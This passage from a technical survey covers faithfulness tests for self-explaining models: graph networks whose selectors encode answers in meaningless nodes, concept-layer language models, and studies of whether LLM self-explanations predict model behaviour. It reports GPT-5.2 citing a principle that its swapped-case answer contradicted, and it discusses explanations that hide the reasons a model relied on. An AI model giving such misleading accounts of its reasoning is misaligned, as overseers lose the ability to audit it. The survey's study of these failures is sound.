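Marcinkevičs and Vogt tested this on simulated data with known links. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of real links found and the share of absent links correctly ruled out. Guessing scores 0.5.

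| Simulated data | SENN for time series | Linear model | Best other neural method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather-like system, milder setting | 0.982 | 0.838 | 0.956 |
| Weather-like system, harsher setting | 0.885 | 0.585 | 0.886 |
| Brain activity | 0.652 | 0.513 | 0.728 |
| Predators and prey | 0.961 | 0.635 | 0.834 |

The clearest advantage was in finding the direction of an effect. In the predator-prey simulation, the signs of the weights showed that prey increase the number of predators (0.932) and that predators reduce the number of prey (0.999). Most of the other neural methods did little better than chance on at least one of these two effects.

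The researchers tuned every method's settings to get the best scores against the known links. This keeps the comparison reasonably fair, but nobody could do it with real data, where the links are unknown. The weights can also miss a real link. If the next value of one variable is the product of two others, a and b, the network can use the value of a as the weight on b. The prediction is then exact, but a itself has a weight of zero, so the method would miss it. The equations of the weather-like system multiply variables in this way. The method still found most of the links there, but the model's form doesn't guarantee that it will.

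Granger causality is also weaker than causation in the everyday sense. A falling barometer helps predict a storm, but pushing the needle down won't cause rain. If air pressure is missing from the data, a perfectly faithful model will give the barometer a large weight.

### Language models with a concept layer

No list of concepts covers everything a text requires, so language models with a concept layer usually need unlabelled units as well. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) combine labelled concept neurons with unlabelled ones to generate text. They train the unlabelled neurons to carry no information about the labelled concepts. Otherwise information about, say, a negative tone could reach the output through both kinds of neuron, and switching off the "negative" neuron would have little effect. This training doesn't prevent a labelled neuron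 from carrying information beyond its concept.

In Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, the unnamed channel is the remainder of the sum. The share of the output that passes through the named concepts depends on how one counts. Suppose two concepts contribute 3.0 and −2.5 to a word's score and the remainder contributes 0.4, for a total of 0.9. The remainder accounts for 44% of the final score, but only 7% of the contributions if one ignores their signs. A more informative test is to delete the remainder and count how often the model still chooses the same word.

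Even a remainder of zero would not show that the named concepts cause the output. In the experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, a model with no remainder reached 92% accuracy using 100 meaningless concepts. Steerling-8B's labels should make its concepts far more meaningful than random ones, but such a large library also leaves a lot of room for leakage.

The evidence that users can steer the model through its concepts comes from its developers, Madsen and colleagues. Like a successful correction, it shows that a concept's number affects the output, but not that the number represents only the named concept. If the number labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, as in their example, increasing it could produce more text about men as well as sport. A test that counted only mentions of sport would still record a complete success.

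Espinosa Zarlenga points out that researchers who steer ordinary language models, using features found after training, treat leakage as unavoidable and try to confine each concept to a known place instead of removing everything else. By that standard, a steering test should also measure what else changes in the text. To test whether the subject itself matters, and not just the number, a researcher would have to edit the prompt. Replacing a male footballer with a male violinist in a story should sharply reduce the "sports" contribution, while making the footballer a woman should leave it about the same.

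## Can tests detect an explanation that does not explain?

An auditor usually can't tell from an explanation alone whether the selector has encoded the answer in it, but can change the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Some of the most direct evidence on how well such tests work comes from graph networks.

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers, and each layer updates a node's list using the lists of its neighbours. The network then combines the lists into one prediction, such as whether the molecule causes mutations. A self-explaining graph network works much like a rationale network, but its selector scores nodes or edges instead of words. Each gets a relevance score between 0 and 1, and a classifier predicts from the high-scoring part of the graph.

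Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, checked several self-explainable graph neural networks and found limitations in both the networks and the measures of faithfulness. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, showed that both the networks and the measures can fail completely.

### A perfect score with a meaningless explanation

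The main example uses graphs of coloured nodes. Each graph has a random number of red and blue nodes, plus one green node and one violet node that connect to nothing. The network has to decide whether there are more blue nodes than red ones.

The selector can count the colours itself. If there are more blue nodes than red, it passes the violet node to the classifier, and otherwise it passes the green one. The classifier outputs "yes" for violet, "no" for green and a probability of 0.5 for anything else. For a graph with five blue nodes and three red ones, the answer is "yes" and the explanation is the violet node. The network is always right, but every graph contains a violet node, so its presence can't be the reason for the answer. Swapping the roles of violet and green gives another network that is always right, in which the violet node explains "no".

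Azzolin and colleagues prove that this solution can achieve the best possible average loss in five published designs: GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN. The theorem assumes that the graph fully determines the label, that the selector gives only its highest or lowest score, and that every graph contains a distinct node for each class. SMGNN, for example, minimises roughly

> prediction error + λ₁ × (average relevance score) + λ₂ × (how far scores are from 0 or 1)

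If the selector gives one node a score of 1 and all the others 0, the first and third terms are zero. In a graph with 50 nodes, the second term is λ₁/50. An explanation can't be empty, so no explanation can give a lower total. Jethani and colleagues had proved a similar result for selectors that choose individual features.

A second theorem drops the requirement that the same nodes appear in every graph. The selector can encode the class with small uninformative patterns, as long as each graph contains a pattern reserved for its class. If these patterns are no larger than the true explanation, the loss is no higher than with the true explanation. Both theorems show only that such solutions exist, so training may still find a better explanation.

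### Necessity and sufficiency tests

A necessity test removes the explanation, which is the highlighted part of the graph, and checks whether the prediction changes. If it doesn't, the network can make the same prediction without that part. A sufficiency test keeps the explanation, alters the rest of the graph and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

The coloured graphs show how a meaningless explanation can pass either kind of test. When a necessity test deletes the violet node, the classifier loses its signal and the output falls to 0.5. The test therefore rates the violet node as necessary, which is true of the classifier but leaves out the counting done by the selector. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that necessity tests are unsuitable for detecting this kind of failure.

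Sufficiency tests differ in what they do to the rest of the graph:

- One common test deletes everything except the explanation. If only the green node remains, there are no red or blue nodes, so blue is not ahead and the answer is still "no". The green explanation passes. The violet one fails, because the network no longer answers "yes".
- Another deletes random edges outside the explanation. This never changes the number of red or blue nodes, so both explanations pass.
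- A third replaces the rest of the graph with the rest of another graph that has the same label. The majority colour stays the same, so both explanations pass again.

The green explanation also passes the necessity test, so requiring an explanation to be both necessary and sufficient wouldn't catch it. EVAL-X, the judge trained on random parts of the input, is hard to use here because deleting random nodes can change the majority colour, which would make the training labels wrong.

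Necessity tests can still catch other failures. In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025), Liu, Ma and colleagues tested two designs that learn typical patterns for each class. When they masked the patterns a network weighted most heavily, its predictions changed little, so those patterns explained poorly how the network recognised the class.

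"Removing" an edge can mean deleting it or only blocking its message, and the two can give different results. Suppose a node averages the messages from three neighbours, so each message has a weight of 1/3. If a tester deletes two of the edges, the remaining message gets a weight of 1, so a message with a value of 6 contributes 6. If the tester keeps the edges but blocks two messages, the remaining message still has a weight of 1/3 and contributes 2.

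Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, 2026) built one ranking of edges for each of two kinds of removal and scored both rankings under both kinds. The two kinds are equivalent for networks that add up messages without weighting them. For networks that weight messages by the number of neighbours or by attention, how the rankings compared depended on the kind of removal in 10 of the 11 cases they could report. In nine of these, each ranking scored better under the removal used to build it. They studied post-hoc explanations, but the same ambiguity affects removal tests on self-explaining networks.

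### A benchmark of explanations known to be wrong

Researchers had mostly judged faithfulness tests by whether the tests agreed with human-defined explanations, or by whether scores worsened as an explanation became more random. Azzolin and colleagues instead used networks known to give wrong explanations. A good test should reject nearly all of these explanations.

In the benchmark, the explanations highlighted the green or violet node in coloured graphs, background regions in handwritten digits converted into graphs of small image regions, carbon or hydrogen atoms in molecules, and commas or full stops in short texts. The three designs were about as accurate as normally trained versions on molecules (78% to 80%, compared with 76% to 81%) and texts (82% to 83%, compared with 83% to 84%). On digits, one design scored 94.7%, compared with 41.8% for its normal version.

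The table shows what percentage of the wrong explanations each test rejected. The ranges cover the three designs, and the last row is a new test that the paper proposes.

| Test | Coloured graphs | Digits | Molecules | Short texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the explanation | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Keep only the explanation | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Delete random edges outside it | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
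| Swap the rest with another graph's | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Extension sufficiency test | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

Several standard tests rejected almost nothing on some datasets. The swap test was excellent on digits and molecules but nearly useless on coloured graphs, so a test that works on one kind of data may not work on another.

In a further experiment, the networks gave explanations that looked right but left out information they relied on. The digit graphs had two coloured corner regions whose colour revealed the label, standing in for a protected attribute such as race. The explanations showed the digit and its surroundings but not the corners. When the researchers gave the corners the colour of a different class, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 0.1% for one network design and 3.4% for the other. It also fell to about 9% when they blacked out the digit, so the networks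 needed both the digit and the corners. A test that deletes random edges rejected none of the first design's explanations and about 16% of the second's, while the new test rejected 51% and 54%. A person comparing these explanations with the digits would probably have approved nearly all of them.

### The extension sufficiency test

The new test keeps the explanation and tries different amounts of the rest of the graph. If G is the whole graph, R the explanation and f the network, the score is

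> EST(R, G) = the largest difference between f(G) and f(G′), for any G′ that contains R and is part of G

An explanation passes if no such G′ changes the prediction. This is close to the "hard stability" of Jin and colleagues, but this test sets no limit on how many features may be added.

Trying every G′ would take too long, so Azzolin and colleagues tried 50 random ones per graph. To make each one, they dropped about half of the nodes outside the explanation and then about half of the remaining edges. They rejected the explanation if any of the 50 changed the prediction or made it highly uncertain.

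The coloured graphs show why the test caught only about half of the wrong explanations there. In the graph with five blue nodes and three red ones, dropping each node with probability one half removes blue's lead about 36% of the time, so fifty tries will almost certainly expose the violet explanation. With 80 blue nodes and 20 red ones, the chance of removing blue's lead is less than one in a billion per try. The explanation would still fail the full definition, because one permitted G′ is the violet node alone, but random sampling almost never produces that G′. Increasing the number of tries towards 1,000 raised the rejection rate for one design to only about 65%. A search that chose which nodes to drop would probably do much better.

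A test that rejected every explanation would score 100% on this benchmark. Azzolin and colleagues therefore also checked the tests on networks whose explanations contained everything relevant (all the nodes of the majority colour, or the whole digit and its surroundings). The new test rejected about 1% of these explanations on coloured graphs and 1% to 7% on digits. The swap test rejected 76% to 93% on coloured graphs and 35% to 86% on digits, so its high scores in the table partly reflect a tendency to reject good explanations as well as bad ones. The paper reports no such check for molecules or texts, which makes the scores of 94% to 97% on molecules harder to interpret.

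False alarms are a particular risk with molecules. Deleting half the atoms can leave fragments unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. The paper accepts this risk because it treats approving a misleading explanation as worse than rejecting a good one. A rejection therefore shows that something outside the explanation can change the output, but not that the network normally relies on it.

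If the prediction survives all 50 random tries, a tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of such deletions would change it. Like other sufficiency tests, this one cannot detect padding, because adding irrelevant nodes to a sufficient explanation leaves it sufficient. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) identify padding as the main reason why networks trained from different random starting points give inconsistent explanations. They attribute the padding to weak penalties on explanation size, but strong penalties encourage the one-node codes.

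### Results after ordinary training

Azzolin and colleagues also trained the three designs in the usual way, with settings that favoured short explanations. The table leaves out two cases where the network was too inaccurate to analyse. The descriptions come from example explanations, in some cases from a single training run.

| Data | Design | Accuracy | Rejected by the new test | What the examples highlighted |
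|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured graphs | GSAT | 100% | 59.3% | One red or one blue node |
| Coloured graphs | DIR | 98.0% | 70.2% | The violet node for "no", usually one blue node for "yes" |
| Coloured graphs | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | Green and violet nodes for "no", nothing for "yes" |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit and some background |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
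| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% | Individual atoms |
| Molecules | SMGNN | 77.9% | 75.2% | Individual atoms |
| Short texts | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | The whole text |
| Short texts | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | Punctuation and common words |
| Short texts | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | Words that express emotion |

The digit results show that meaningless explanations can arise unintentionally. They also show that a selector can work well, since GSAT found the digits and the test rejected very few of its explanations. A separate comparison with the true digit regions gave consistent results. On a scale where random scores get 50 and perfect ones 100, GSAT's relevance scores got 82.5 and SMGNN's got 43.2.

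Engineers need to test each trained network on its own kind of data, whatever its design, because SMGNN failed badly on digits but seemed to do well on texts. They also need to read the rejection rates alongside the explanations. GSAT's explanations on texts highlighted every word, which gave the reader no information, yet its 0% rejection rate there looks like the best result in the table.

These rates don't show how often the problem occurs in practice, because the settings were chosen to give short explanations. DIR, for example, could show only 1% of each coloured graph, compared with 50% in its usual configuration. But someone who wants a brief explanation may well choose such settings.

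### The smallest explanation and the complete one

GSAT's explanations for the coloured graphs are harder to judge. A single blue node is relevant to whether blue is ahead, and the network would probably give the same answer if that node were the whole graph. But the node doesn't show that the network compared two totals. In one training run, the test that keeps only the explanation rejected 0.9% of these explanations, while the extension test rejected 58.7%.

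*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) explains why networks tend towards such answers. The paper assumes a network with perfect accuracy, a selector that gives only extreme scores, and a classifier that applies the true rule to whatever it receives, which rules out secret codes. Under these conditions, several common training methods reach their lowest loss exactly when each explanation is the smallest part of the graph that gives the same prediction.

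A smallest explanation may reveal little about a network's rule. Suppose one network checks whether a graph has at least one edge and another checks whether every node has an edge. Whenever both answer "yes" for a graph, a single edge is a smallest explanation for either network, even though the networks give different answers for a graph with one edge and one isolated node. For that graph, the second network answers "no", and a user would expect the explanation to be the isolated node. But any of the three nodes on its own also gives "no", so any of them counts as a smallest explanation.

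The smallest explanations can also fail a necessity test even when nothing is wrong with the network. If a graph has ten edges and the network's rule is "has at least one edge", any single edge is enough to guarantee the prediction. But removing that edge doesn't change the prediction, because nine others remain. An explanation that highlights only one edge therefore scores zero for necessity. It also scores zero on the paper's measure of faithfulness, which is zero whenever necessity or sufficiency is zero. The explanation would have to include all ten edges to score above zero for necessity.

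A smallest explanation gives one thing that would produce the prediction, while a faithful one by this measure has to cover all the alternatives. The two standards differ less when the task is to find a particular pattern, such as a chemical group. The smallest explanation is then the pattern itself, and adding back more of the molecule can't change a positive answer. For tasks such as counting, one proposal is to add a readable rule based on node features, so that the selector can focus on patterns of connections.

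### Running the network on its own explanation

Another test feeds the explanation back into the network as a new input. If the highlighted part contains the real evidence, the selector should highlight the same part again. In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) linked this consistency to faithfulness and trained networks to have it. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that each of the four designs they studied often changed its explanation on the second run.

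An edge that is still present on the second run may get a new score, even though the network's weights haven't changed. The selector scores an edge using information that its nodes have gathered from their neighbours, and on the second run low-scoring edges pass on less of that information. On a standard artificial dataset, the important edges kept their scores, and the changes mostly affected edges that didn't matter to the task. One proposed explanation is that networks learn a definite signal for important edges and for some unimportant ones, and that the scores of the rest depend mainly on their surroundings.

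Stronger size penalties eventually made important edges unstable as well. Accuracy fell to 81% under the strongest penalty tested, compared with about 95–97% under weaker ones.

They use the instability to clean up explanations:

> new score = first score × (1 − η × change between runs), or 0 if this is negative

η controls the strength of the correction. With η = 1, an edge that scores 0.9 and then 0.3 gets a corrected score of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. An edge that scores 0.8 and then 0.78 gets 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784, so the more stable edge now ranks higher. In all 16 combinations of four designs and four datasets, the correction brought explanations closer to the known correct edges, by up to 3.9 percentage points, and added about 4% to 6% more computation. Results on a sufficiency test were mixed, so there is better evidence that the correction improves plausibility than that it improves faithfulness.

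Consistency also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because a perfectly consistent network can still give a meaningless one. In the coloured example, running the network on the green node alone produces the green node again, because blue still isn't ahead. Inconsistency is still a useful warning about particular edges.

### Whether an explanation helps an observer

A more direct test is to check whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Suppose an observer knows that the network answered "yes" for the graph with five blue nodes and three red ones, and must predict its answer after two blue nodes turn red. The violet node is still there, so an observer who trusts the explanation will predict "yes", but the network will answer "no". An explanation that mentioned the totals of blue and red nodes would have led to the right prediction.

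Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this test to explanations that language models write for their own answers. The observer, another language model, sees a question, the model's answer and a related question. It predicts the answer to the related question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

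> gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20 = 30%. A gain of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they misled the observer.

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and used 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions described a person by a list of features and asked for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient had heart disease. The two questions in a pair differed in at most two features. The gain, averaged over five observers, ranged from 11% to 37%.

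The explanations often helped, but 5% to 15% were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

A gain doesn't prove that an explanation describes the model's own computation. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family, and remained at 28% or more. They reasonably take this drop as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But explanations from a model that could not see inside the one it was explaining still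 provided most of the benefit. Much of the benefit probably came from a sensible account of how anyone might answer the question.

The result also depends on the questions, with an average gain of 43% for diabetes and only 6% for moral dilemmas. A good average doesn't prove that any single explanation gives the model's real reasons. The study did not test models that try to hide their reasons, so the average gives little assurance about them. In the coloured example, testing only related graphs in which blue stayed ahead would never expose the violet explanation.

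In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran the same kind of test with both people and language models as observers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this kind of test to compare models' own explanations with feature scores put into words. Researchers could test a SENN's relevance scores the same way.

Unexpected behaviour in real conversations is harder to predict. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for such behaviour and then edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts to explain a short program. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

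An observer then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that interpret a model's internal activity did not improve the observer's predictions over reading the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature being edited and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.
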